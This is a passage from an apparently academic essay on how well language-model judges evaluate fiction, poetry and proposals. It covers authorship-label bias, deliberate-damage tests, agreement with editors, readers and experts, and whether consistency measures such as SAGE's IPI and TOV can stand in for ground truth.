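Both essays seem to support the view that an authorship label should not change a verdict. But Barthes's argument also creates a problem for testers, because if a text has no fixed meaning, two readings of it can differ without either being a mistake.

In "Categories of Art" (1970), the philosopher Kendall Walton argued that a work's origins are relevant to judging it. He imagined a society that has no painting but makes "guernicas", reliefs with the colors and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces molded into all kinds of terrain. Its members would see Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica. The picture looks violent and dynamic to us, but it might look cold or lifeless to them, because they would be struck by the flatness that we ignore as standard for a painting.

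Walton concluded that a work's aesthetic qualities depend on the category in which people perceive it, and that only some categories are correct. The correct category depends partly on what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognized. Nobody can establish those facts by looking at the work alone. Two objects that look exactly alike could therefore differ in aesthetic quality because of who made them and when.

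If Walton is right, a judge that responds to an authorship label may not be making an error. Regular meter might be standard in verse by a language model but an achievement in verse by a child. But his argument makes a fact about the author relevant only if it helps determine the work's category. Anyone defending the label effect would have to show that AI writing is its own category, and that belonging to it changes how good this particular passage is.

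An invariance test thus presupposes an answer to the philosophical question, and the answer depends on the purpose of the verdict.

| Should the verdict change with... | Match to a stated style | Forecast of a prize | Value as a literary achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| the order of reading? | No | No | No |
| a typo in the instructions? | No | No | No |
| an AI author instead of a human? | No | Yes, if the prize excludes AI | Disputed |
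| the year of writing? | No | Yes, if only new books can enter | Disputed |

Haverals and Martin's judges had to pick the better match for a given style, so the task supplied the category, and the labels' effect on their choices is hard to defend even on Walton's view. Rospocher and colleagues, by contrast, asked about a story's chance of winning a prize. A model that gives an openly AI-written story a lower chance is probably right, given this year's disputes over the Commonwealth and Caine prizes. Whether the model is also right to rate the story lower for beauty depends on whether one accepts Walton's view or his opponents'.

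Some of the label effects are errors on any theory of taste. One of Queneau's exercises is a lipogram that avoids the letter "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter, while GPT-4's version uses it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version on 29 percent of runs when the labels were true and 64 percent when they were reversed. GPT-4o mini even praised it for leaving out the letter. Language models are known to be poor at spelling tasks, which may explain why they missed the violations, but not why they missed them more often under a human's name. People chose GPT-4's version less often when the labels were reversed, 18 percent of the time compared with 39, but only about 30 people saw each version of the labels, so the difference could be due to chance.

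Popov found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 marks an exam answer higher when it is attributed to Claude than to a rival, but marks an article on chess lower. This is also hard to defend, because even someone who thinks authorship matters would need to explain why its effect reverses.

### Damaging the work on purpose

A judge that gives every work the same mark passes every invariance test. The complementary test is to make a work worse and check that the mark drops.

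Comparing existing good and bad works is less conclusive than deliberately damaging a work, because with deliberate damage the researcher knows which version is worse and why. Phan and colleagues found that the share of critical flaws human reviewers caught was 4.9 percentage points higher in rejected papers than in accepted ones, while the reviews by five automated systems scored about the same for both groups. But the human reviews had helped decide which papers were rejected, so some of that difference comes from how the papers were selected.

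Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, damaged six real proposals to the EPSRC, which funds engineering and physical science in the UK, in 42 different ways. They inflated budgets, shortened timetables, removed key staff and deleted explanations of technical abbreviations. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that runs on a single machine and so kept the proposals private, then reviewed the damaged proposals as a whole, section by section, or as a simulated council of five reviewers with different priorities. Three other models checked whether each review criticized the damage or an obvious consequence of it.

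| Reviews that clearly identified the damage | Whole proposal | By section | Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the funding call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timetable | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Team's competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |

The overall detection rate was 21.2 percent, with half credit for partial identification. The rates were highest for fit with the funding call, but these are not quite comparable with the others because Thorne and colleagues altered the call instead of the proposal in those cases.

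The model almost never noticed damage to clarity unless it worked section by section, and it did not object to unexplained abbreviations under any method. Thorne and colleagues suggest that it worked out the missing meanings from context and so found nothing to criticize. If so, being good at inferring meaning makes a model a poor judge of whether other readers will follow the text. The experienced reviewers Thorne and colleagues consulted had complained about this kind of obscurity.

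The study covers one model and six computer science proposals from one university. It gives no detection rate for human reviewers, who also leave many faults unmentioned. In this sample, the section-by-section method detected the most damage and also gave the most repeatable scores, with an ICC of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for the whole-proposal method and 0.11 for the council.

A model can mention a fault without lowering the score for it. When the model read the whole proposal at once, its scores for the same version had a variance of 0.80 on a six-point scale. With that much noise, a tester would need about 26 runs of each version to detect a half-point drop in the average score at two standard errors.

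Damage tests also depend on a judgment that the change makes the text worse. Deleting the connecting words from a grant proposal makes it worse, but Queneau's "Telegraphic" exercise omits them on purpose. If the damage is deleted text, a judge that merely rewarded length would lower its mark and appear to have noticed the fault. Requiring the review to name the fault, as Thorne and colleagues did, keeps such a judge from passing the test.

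## How AI verdicts compare with those of readers, experts and editors

Unless a work has been deliberately damaged, researchers have to compare an AI judge's verdicts with people's verdicts, and the result depends heavily on whose they choose. In one set of 90 poems, the AI judges agreed closely with magazine editors, while ordinary readers preferred the poems that no editor had accepted.

### Where a poem was published

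*Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, by Piotr Sawicki and colleagues, reports how well Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, both from 2024, could recover the three tiers in a set of 90 poems that Carolyn Lamb, Daniel Brown and Charles Clarke assembled in 2015. Thirty poems came from *Poetry*, a leading English-language magazine, thirty from smaller magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem, and thirty from a beginners' forum that accepts anything. Lamb and colleagues picked forum poems that had received no positive comments.

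Sawicki and colleagues first had the models assign poems to tiers, one poem at a time. They then had Claude rank all 90 poems for quality in one request, and did this ten times with the poems in different orders. GPT-4o ranked all 90 in only 3 of 20 attempts. Finally, both models ranked the poems within 100 random sets of 15, with five from each tier, and the researchers averaged each poem's positions.

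| Rank correlation with the tiers | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One poem at a time | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| All 90 poems together | 0.57 | – |
| Sets of 15 poems | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The researchers calculated the correlations for ranked poems by comparing each poem's tier with the tier implied by its place in the ranking. With three equal tiers, a correlation of 0.87 means that at most 16 of the 90 poems fell in the wrong tier. When Claude judged the poems one at a time, it put 36 in the wrong tier.

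Ranking a set forces a model to distinguish between the poems. When classifying them one at a time, Claude called 47 of the 90 medium, and an older version of GPT-4 called none bad. Averaging probably helped too, because each poem's final place combined about 17 rankings, while its classification came from one reading. But averaging can't be the whole explanation, since ten rankings of all 90 poems did no better than the single readings.

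The rankings were also repeatable. In the ten repeat runs on one set of 15 poems, the ICC for a single ranking by quality was 0.94 for Claude and 0.89 for GPT-4o, though a high ICC is easy to get with a set this varied. GPT-4o's marks from 1 to 5 were less stable, with an ICC of 0.67.

It's less clear what the models were measuring. Sawicki and colleagues also asked about innovativeness, defined as being unlike other poems the model had seen, and similarity, defined as the opposite. Claude's two rankings should have been roughly reversed, but it placed the *Poetry* poems highest and the forum poems lowest on both, which suggests a strong halo effect.

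The models may also have recognized some of the poems, which were at least eight years old. The instructions asked for each poem's author and title in the answer, so the models may have seen the poets' names. They could then have inferred a poem's tier from a familiar name without judging the poem. Sawicki and colleagues didn't test for this.

The people in Lamb's original study were nonexperts recruited online. Their quality ratings correlated −0.33 with the tiers and their enjoyment −0.45, so they tended to prefer the forum poems. Only their novelty ratings correlated positively with the editors' choices, at 0.38. Sawicki and colleagues conclude that the models outperformed these readers, which is true if the aim is to match editors. If the aim were to please these readers, reversing Claude's ranking would probably work better.

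Editors' decisions are an imperfect record of merit. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a 1975 experiment in which Chuck Ross retyped a novel by Jerzy Kosinski that had won the National Book Award and submitted it under a pseudonym. The publisher Houghton Mifflin praised the writing and style but rejected it. One rejection is weak evidence, since publishers also consider sales. Editors might also choose differently on a second reading, as conference committees do, but few would replace a poem from *Poetry* with one from the forum. The three tiers are therefore a fairly dependable criterion for large differences in quality, but not for differences within a tier.

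### What Reddit voted for

Votes measure popularity more directly. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a prompt, and other users vote for the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) paired stories written for the same prompt and tested whether AI judges could pick the one with more votes.

Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story had appeared later, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. Each story needed at least 10 votes, and the gap between the two had to be at least 25 percent. The longer story had more votes in 65 percent of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 pairs for testing, all from 2023 or later, and 43,827 older pairs for training.

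| Judge | Picked the story with more votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained on the votes | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 58% |

Training improved a small Llama model by about 20 points, enough to overtake much larger ones. It gives each story a score s and calculates the chance that story A beats story B as 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>A</sub> − s<sub>B</sub>)</sup>). Training adjusts the scores to make the actual winners as probable as possible. Another kind of trained judge named the winner directly and did about as well, but fell to 72 percent when it had to explain its reasoning first.

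Tests with a smaller model showed that these precautions mattered. A judge trained without the rule about posting times was right only 65 percent of the time. Without the balancing for length, accuracy leveled off at 70 percent and the judge strongly preferred longer stories, much like the word counter.

Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs to find out what voters favored. Many winners had a surprising twist or a good joke. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, and in the winning story a singer bows to thunderous applause and then opens the shampoo. Many losing stories were dry or hard to follow, but they did not typically contain grammatical mistakes. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that votes can also reflect an author's reputation or the time of day.

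Since nobody can rerun the voting, we don't know how high a perfect judge would score. Suppose that in 85 percent of pairs, the story with more votes is the one the forum's readers really prefer. A judge that always picked the real favorite would then score 85 percent. A judge that scored 73 percent would be picking the real favorite about 83 percent of the time, if its mistakes were unrelated to the errors in the vote.

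The trained judge's rankings matched other readers' preferences only weakly. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and showed 46 new readers the stories that the judge ranked best and worst for each prompt. The readers preferred the story ranked best 56.4 percent of the time. This is a weak result for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues take it as confirmation that the judge generalizes.

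The trained judge did about as well as guessing on several sets of preferences about edited or AI-written text, many of them from experts. Its accuracy was 47 percent on 144 comparisons from a study of *New Yorker* stories and 48 percent on 1,210 comparisons of edited drafts, but 67 percent on another set. It had learned what the users of one forum like, which is useful for predicting their votes.

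### What experts think of a story

The *New Yorker* comparisons come from *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), an early test of AI judges against experts. The researchers took 12 stories from the magazine, summarized each plot in one sentence, and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each write a story of similar length from each summary. Ten experts, including writing teachers and literary agents, read the stories without knowing who wrote them. For each story, three experts answered 14 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ending worked and whether the characters felt developed.

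The *New Yorker* stories passed 85 percent of these tests, compared with 30 percent for Claude's stories, 28 percent for GPT-4's and 9 percent for GPT-3.5's. The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests, with an average kappa of 0.41, but their counts of the tests each story passed had a correlation of 0.69. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average count from three experts would have a reliability of about 0.87, which makes it a good standard for comparison.

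The same three models then answered the 14 questions themselves. Their average kappas with the majority of the experts were 0.02 for GPT-3.5, 0.04 for GPT-4 and −0.01 for Claude, so they agreed with the experts about as often as expected by chance. GPT-4 did best on originality of thought, where its kappa was 0.31. All three models are long obsolete, so these results are weak evidence about today's models.

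More recent studies have found some agreement, but how much depends on the quality being judged. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 short Persian literary texts, many only a sentence long. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Five annotators rated the texts on a three-point scale, and the table gives the average rank correlation between the models' ratings and the annotators' average ratings.

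| Quality | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency (variety of ideas) | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Overall creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The models were worst at judging how attractive or moving a text was. The annotators' attractiveness ratings correlated 0.57 with their creativity ratings, so they were not just noise. Showing the models examples of human ratings didn't consistently help, and neither did taking a majority vote or having several models debate.

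Modarres and colleagues also built simple statistical measures, such as the variety of words in a text. These matched the annotators' ratings of originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best AI judge did, or better. Agreement with the annotators on those three qualities is therefore no proof that an AI judge understands literature.

AI ratings of surprise also match people's poorly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) used 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated each story from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities, in a separate request for each quality to limit halo effects. On the human-written stories, Kendall's tau between its ratings and people's was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity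 and 0.01 for surprise.

Tau is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. For scores that follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.31 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. The human ratings were also a weak criterion, because each story had only about 2.2 of them, most from people without literary expertise. If each of these readers was as reliable as one of the Dutch readers of novel fragments (0.18), even a perfect judge's scores would be expected to correlate at only about 0.57 with the average rating. By that standard the judge did rather well on elaboration. Its result for surprise would not count as a success however noisy the ratings were. Part of the problem was that the judge gave the human-written stories an average of 4.77 out of 5 for surprise, which left little room to tell them apart.

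The AI judge gave the AI-written stories even higher marks, with all 100 getting a 5 for both creativity and originality. Tutone and colleagues see this as a strong bias toward AI writing. The evidence is mixed, because people also rated the AI stories slightly higher on ten of the 11 qualities, though most of those differences could be chance. For creativity, the judge rated the AI stories 0.10 points higher than the human stories, and people rated them 0.11 points higher. The judge's gap was larger than people's for several other qualities, including originality (0.32 points compared with 0.05), and its preference may be stronger than these scores show because the scale ends at 5. People gave the human stories a higher average only for surprise, where the judge gave the AI stories a higher average.

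High agreement figures can be misleading too. *Constrained Semantic Decompression in LLMs through Persian Proverb-Conditioned Story Generation* (2026) treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as a fourth annotator alongside three people, and reports an ICC of 0.83 for the overall quality of stories based on proverbs. That is the reliability of the four annotators' average rating, and it converts to about 0.55 for a single annotator. Both figures also reflect how well the three people agreed with one another, so the ICC would stay fairly high even if Gemini agreed with them much less.

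Experts and ordinary readers can set different standards for prose as well as poetry. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026) compared two AI judges with experts and paid online workers who had rated the same summaries. On coherence, consistency and relevance, the AI judges agreed with the experts much more than the workers did, with Krippendorff's alpha higher by 0.41 to 0.99. On fluency, both the AI judges and the workers had negative agreement with the experts.

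Yet the judges' internal activations (the numbers a language model computes as it reads) seem to have contained the information needed to rate fluency. Simple statistical models trained on those activations reached an alpha of 0.42 to 0.60. The AI marks for fluency were far lower than the experts' marks, so some of the disagreement probably came from how the judges used the scale. If the same is true of stories, an AI judge's poor agreement with experts may understate how much information about a story's quality the model's activations contain.

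Models can also agree with experts by relying on clues outside the work's substance. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and Karlstrøm, 2026) compared three models from 2024 and 2025 with a university department's ratings of 58 of its own published articles. The models' scores correlated moderately with the ratings whether they read the full text or only the title and abstract. The paper concludes that the models were guessing the ratings rather than evaluating the research. An experienced reviewer can also learn something about an article's quality from its abstract, but no one can check a proof or an experiment that way.

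For some qualities, people don't agree enough for their judgments to serve as a standard for AI judges. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which people labeled texts as "AI slop" or not, and the kappa between pairs of labelers ranged from −0.15 to 0.29. An AI judge that matched one of those people would probably disagree with another.

### When errors and length are equal

Published poems may have fewer clumsy lines than forum poems, so a judge could do well just by noticing mistakes. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in *Beyond Correctness*. They had 20 models write texts in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction, and discarded those with serious errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs that differed clearly in score but not greatly in length.

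Fourteen AI judges, mostly from 2025, picked the annotators' favorite 53.9 percent of the time on average. Ying and colleagues describe this as no better than chance, but the judges differed considerably. Doubao 1.5 Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, picked the favorite in 68.7 percent of the English pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 65.7 percent. OpenAI's o3 picked it in only 42.0 percent of the Chinese pairs, nearly four standard errors below the 50 percent expected from guessing. A score that low over 600 pairs means o3 had some preference that tended to be the opposite of the annotators'.

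It is hard to tell how good a standard the annotators' verdicts are. A pair qualified only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, which always happens unless someone calls a tie. The scores also had to differ by at least a point, which was a stricter requirement. The best evidence that the verdicts contain a consistent signal is that RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small model trained to judge, predicted 81.8 percent of them in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese, so general-purpose judges were missing something that a model could detect.

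Ying and colleagues also stress that accuracy varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80 percent of English poetry pairs and 35 percent of English scripts. These figures are weaker evidence of a difference than they seem, because the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts. With 23 pairs, chance alone would often move the result by 10 percentage points.

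### When AI judges agree with each other

On the scripts, 13 of the 14 judges picked the annotators' favorite less than half of the time, and the average was 32 percent. If the judges had been guessing independently, about half of them would have scored above 50 percent. They must have had something in common, whether a taste in scripts or a habit such as favoring the first text. A comfortable majority on a panel of these judges would have chosen the script the annotators didn't prefer.

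AI judges' marks can correlate more strongly with one another than with quality. Suppose each judge's marks are the sum of three unrelated parts: quality, with a variance of 1; a liking for polished prose that all the judges share, with a variance of 2; and the judge's own noise, with a variance of 1. The correlation between any two judges' marks is then 3/4, or 0.75, but the correlation between each judge's marks and quality is only 1/√4, or 0.50. Averaging the marks of an unlimited number of judges removes the noise but raises the correlation with quality only to 1/√3, or about 0.58.

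*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025) compares AI judges' scores with human experts' scores for 150 poems that models wrote in the style of the Tang dynasty. The AI judges largely agreed with one another, but the rank correlation between their scores and the experts' was 0.31 for how well the poems fit their theme and 0.30 for the authenticity of the language. The experts clearly preferred the poems by Qwen, a Chinese model, but for those poems the AI judges' scores did not correlate significantly with the experts' on any quality.

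Some of the AI judges' disagreement with the experts was error rather than a difference in taste. Classical Chinese verse has rules of prosody that a reader can check. The experts found serious violations, which the AI judges as a group failed to mark down. The paper attributes this to overlapping gaps in the models' training data, including a lack of material that teaches the rules. That explanation fits Kishore's warning about shared blind spots, though comparing scores can't confirm it.

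Shared taste could also come from post-training, in which developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested one version of this idea with very short stories written by models at different stages of training. Post-training made the models' own writing more predictable but barely changed how much they favored predictable writing when judging. If AI judges do share a taste for the predictable, most of it may develop before post-training.

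Agreement between AI models can still help predict whether people will share their verdict. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), three AI judges compared corrections of ungrammatical text, and four people then judged 50 pairs on which the AI judges had been unanimous and 50 on which they had split. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the AI verdict on 77.4 percent of the unanimous pairs and 57.9 percent of the split ones. The samples are small enough that chance could explain the gap, but it makes sense that the split pairs had lower agreement, because a split vote often means that a choice is close, and close choices are harder for everyone. Grammar has firmer rules than fiction, so unanimous AI verdicts on short stories may deserve less trust.

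### Wide and narrow ranges of quality

The same judge could produce both a correlation of 0.87 for poems and an accuracy of 53.9 percent for matched texts, because random errors affect rankings more when works are close in quality. Suppose the judge's scores equal a work's quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. In a varied set of works where quality has a standard deviation of 2, its scores correlate 2/√(2² + 1²), or 0.89, with quality. On a shortlist where the standard deviation of quality is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5/√(0.5² + 1²), or 0.45. The judge would pick the better of two works 98 percent of the time if they were 3 points apart in quality, and 64 percent of the time if they were half a point apart.

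The poetry study shows this effect within a single set of works. When Claude ranked sets of 15 poems for quality, with 15 points for first place and 1 for last, the *Poetry* poems averaged 11.7, the poems from smaller magazines 9.1 and the forum poems 3.3. The gap between the two lower tiers was more than twice the gap between the two upper ones. A judge that perfectly recognized the forum poems but ordered the other 60 at random would have a correlation of about 0.75 with the tiers. So most of Claude's 0.87 correlation could come from distinguishing edited poems from beginners' work, which is much less than an editor at *Poetry* has to do.

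*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between two tasks. An AI judge gave human narratives an average of 2.69 and AI narratives 2.02. Given the spread of the scores, it would rate a random human narrative above a random AI one about three times in four. The same judge then scored papers that a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected, matched on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation. Accepted papers averaged 2.84 and rejected ones 2.85. Matching removed most of the obvious differences between the two groups, but it also made the conference's decisions a less reliable criterion, because committees often disagree about borderline papers. Even an ideal judge might have found little difference between the groups.

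In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), several models could tell published articles that experts had recommended from those they hadn't, using only titles and abstracts, but none could reliably distinguish different levels of quality.

Advertising is an extreme case. For *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) had 678 people who work in advertising and marketing compare ideas from 16 models, in 11,012 comparisons. The practitioners barely distinguished the models, and Bhat and colleagues estimate that the best would beat the worst only 61 percent of the time. Three AI judges then ranked the models under three sets of instructions on three tasks, and their rankings correlated between 0.04 and 0.63 with the practitioners'. All 27 correlations were positive, but only five were above 0.5, roughly the level needed to rule out chance with 16 models.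 Bhat and colleagues conclude that AI judges can't replace people for this work. A fairer test would compare the AI judges' agreement with that of a second group of practitioners, and the data suggest that a second group might not reproduce the first group's ranking very closely either.

Human raters also agree more when the work they judge varies widely in quality. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* cites a 2004 study by Baer, Kaufman and Gentile that found extremely high agreement among raters of teenagers' essays, poems and stories. Teenagers' writing probably varies more in quality than the manuscripts that reach a journal, where reviewers agree much less.

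A narrow range of quality can't explain every failure. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts found the *New Yorker* stories far better than the AI-written ones. If we pool all 14 tests, a judge that answered yes to every question about the *New Yorker* stories and no to every question about the others would have had a kappa of about 0.53 with an individual expert's answers. GPT-4's kappa with the majority of the experts was 0.04, even though the works were easy to tell apart in quality and the majority's answers were a fairly reliable criterion.

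## Whether consistency can replace ground truth

An AI judge that matches editors may disagree with ordinary readers, and its correlation with either group can be low simply because the human verdicts are noisy. A test that needed no human verdicts would avoid both problems. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the best case that such a test can work. They released their test, SAGE, in December 2025 and argue that a judge's consistency can serve as a proxy for its accuracy.

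### A test with no human labels

SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question, and may call a tie. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six, so they are closer in quality. A full run with an inexpensive judge costs less than $7.

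Feng and colleagues calculate two measures from the verdicts. Intra-pair instability (IPI) is the share of pairs on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts in the two orders. Weak total order violation (TOV) is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

Suppose a judge compares four stories.

| Pair | Choice in one order | Choice in the other order |
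|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| C and A | C | C |
| A and D | A | A |
| B and D | B | B |
| C and D | C | D |

Only the verdicts on C and D conflict, so IPI is 1/6, or 0.17. But the judge also prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Breaking that cycle takes two changes, because the judge gave each of those verdicts twice, and making the verdicts on C and D agree takes one more. TOV is therefore 3, and three changes would produce the ranking A, B, C, D, for example.

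Feng and colleagues compared both measures with error rates on labeled questions across 13 models and found that more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors. The rank correlation between IPI and errors was 0.80 on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where one answer is correct and the other is wrong but superficially appealing, and 0.89 on the 599 SAGE questions that have labels because they came from RewardBench2. For TOV, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.88. The LLMBar result is more impressive because a judge could be perfectly consistent there while always choosing the appealing wrong answer.

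Even good judges did badly on the hard version, as this selection shows.

| Judge | IPI, easy | IPI, hard | TOV, hard | Choices that matched the judge's own scores, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 | 0.25 | 4.1 | 33% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.13 | 0.39 | 6.1 | 29% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.14 | 0.44 | 6.7 | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 | 8.9 | 40% |
| People | 0.15 | 0.33 | 6.5 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent of the 13 models, but its verdicts still conflicted on a quarter of the hard pairs. The human judges were 20 graduate students, who judged a sample of 50 questions. Feng and colleagues conclude from these results that human annotation is an unreliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different students, so the human figure of 0.33 measures disagreement between people, while the models' figures measure each model's disagreement with itself.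 The data don't show how often a single student would have reversed a verdict.

### From 13 models to one verdict

TOV adds little to IPI in these results. Every conflicting pair needs at least one change, so with 15 pairs TOV can't be less than 15 times IPI. On the hard version, that minimum is 3.75 out of a TOV of 4.08 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and conflicts between the two orders account for 89 to 98 percent of TOV across the 13 models. The four correlations are therefore mostly evidence about one kind of consistency, sensitivity to order and random noise, and provide little evidence about cycles.

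The sample is also only 13 models, so a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.45 to 0.94. The real uncertainty is larger because 11 of the models came from four developers. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025. More capable models may be both more consistent and more accurate, which would produce the correlation even if making a particular judge more consistent did not make it more accurate.

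Feng and colleagues offer a reason to expect a direct link. If a correct ranking exists, TOV sets a minimum on the judge's errors, as reversals do. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, that minimum is about 14 percent of its verdicts. But TOV doesn't set a maximum either. A judge that calls every pair a tie has an IPI and a TOV of zero, and so does one that ranks by word count.

The correlation also doesn't show how far to trust an individual verdict that stays the same in both orders. Suppose a judge never calls a tie and reverses itself on 25 percent of pairs, so it is right exactly half the time on those pairs. Its stable verdicts are right 77 percent of the time if its overall accuracy is 70 percent, but 43 percent of the time if its overall accuracy is 45 percent. Calculating the accuracy of the stable verdicts therefore requires the overall accuracy, which is what the test was supposed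 to replace.

Judges rank differently on different tests of consistency. Feng and colleagues also had each judge score the answers one at a time and checked whether its scores matched its choices. GPT-5 Chat came eighth by IPI on the hard version but first on this test. Llama 3.1 8B went from last to third, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to eighth. Someone choosing a judge by consistency alone would still need outside evidence to decide which kind of consistency matters.

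Applying SAGE to taste requires further extrapolation. RewardBench2's questions test factuality, exact instructions, mathematics, safety and focus, and its labels treat one answer as better. A judge that wavers over which of two proofs is valid lacks skill, but it may waver between two good poems because they are equally good. The evidence closest to taste is limited but discouraging, since the most consistent of Hatzel and colleagues' four AI reviewers agreed least with people. Finding a correlation like SAGE's among 13 judges of fiction would be much better evidence than extrapolating from mathematics.

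One of SAGE's findings shows the circularity. SAGE reports that having several copies of a model debate usually makes judgments worse, and its evidence is that the inconsistency score (IPI) for Qwen3 4B rose from 0.13 to 0.33 on the easy version. This shows that debate made the judge less consistent, but not that its verdicts became less accurate. For stories, a debate might bring out merits on both sides.

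### Must taste be transitive?

The claim that a cycle contains at least one error assumes that each work has a single level of quality. Suppose an editor marks three stories on three criteria.

| Story | Plot | Prose | Originality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 5 | 19 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 9 | 20 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 6 | 17 |

The editor prefers whichever story is better on more criteria. A beats B on plot and prose, B beats C on plot and originality, and C beats A on prose and originality. The editor has applied one rule without error and would give the same verdicts in any order on any day, so IPI is zero. TOV is 2 because the preferences form a cycle.

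Adding up the marks would remove the cycle by producing the ranking B, A, C. But that assumes a point of plot is worth as much as a point of originality, which few editors would defend. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same kind of cycle among voters in 1785. Three AI judges with transitive preferences can also produce a cycle by majority vote, so a cycle in a panel's verdicts doesn't prove that any member has inconsistent preferences. This may partly explain why SAGE's human verdicts, which came from many people, had a TOV on the hard version well above the minimum set by their IPI (6.5 compared with 5.0).

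A cycle still causes trouble for a magazine with room for one story. Say the editor prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she compares A with B and then the winner with C, she prints C. Starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. Each comparison is defensible, but the final choice depends on the order in which she makes them. Transitivity is therefore a reasonable requirement for a procedure that has to pick a winner, even if it isn't for taste.

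A judge can also produce cycles by changing its criteria from pair to pair. It might weigh humor when one story is funny and atmosphere when one is a ghost story. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference" and treat it as a defect. They tested for it by having a judge write one rubric per question and apply it to every pair. On the hard version, IPI fell by 16.1 percent and TOV by 11.0 percent. Shifting criteria may explain some of the inconsistency, but most of it remained. In fiction, a fixed rubric could also make judgments worse, since a standard suited to the ghost story might miss what is good about the funny one.

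Many apparent violations of transitivity involve ties. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B and found that its scores conflicted with its choices on 23.3 percent of pairs, and that 15.2 percent of small groups of answers violated transitivity. In most of those groups, the judge called A and B equal and B and C equal, but not A and C. This pattern needn't be irrational, because a judge that can't detect a difference of less than half a point will produce it for works worth 6.0, 6.4 and 6.8.

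Wang and colleagues reduced the conflicts by changing how they read the judge's verdicts, while keeping the model the same. They replaced the five-point scale with a 100-point one and averaged the possible marks, weighted by probability. For choices, they added each outcome's probabilities across the two orders instead of recording a tie whenever the orders disagreed. Conflicts between scores and choices fell to 14.9 percent and transitivity violations to 4.4 percent. Exact agreement with human-verified choices rose by only 1.2 to 6.9 percent across models of different sizes. A user can evidently remove most of a judge's intransitivity without making it much better at judging.

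### Do cycles identify bad judges or hard cases?

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, provide the best evidence that cycles reveal something about a judge. They had eight small open models, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters, compare summaries of news articles and replies in conversations. They then estimated the quality of each text and the reliability of each judge together, without human labels. In their model, the probability that judge k prefers text i to text j is

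P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(s<sub>i</sub> − s<sub>j</sub>)/σ<sub>k</sub></sup>)

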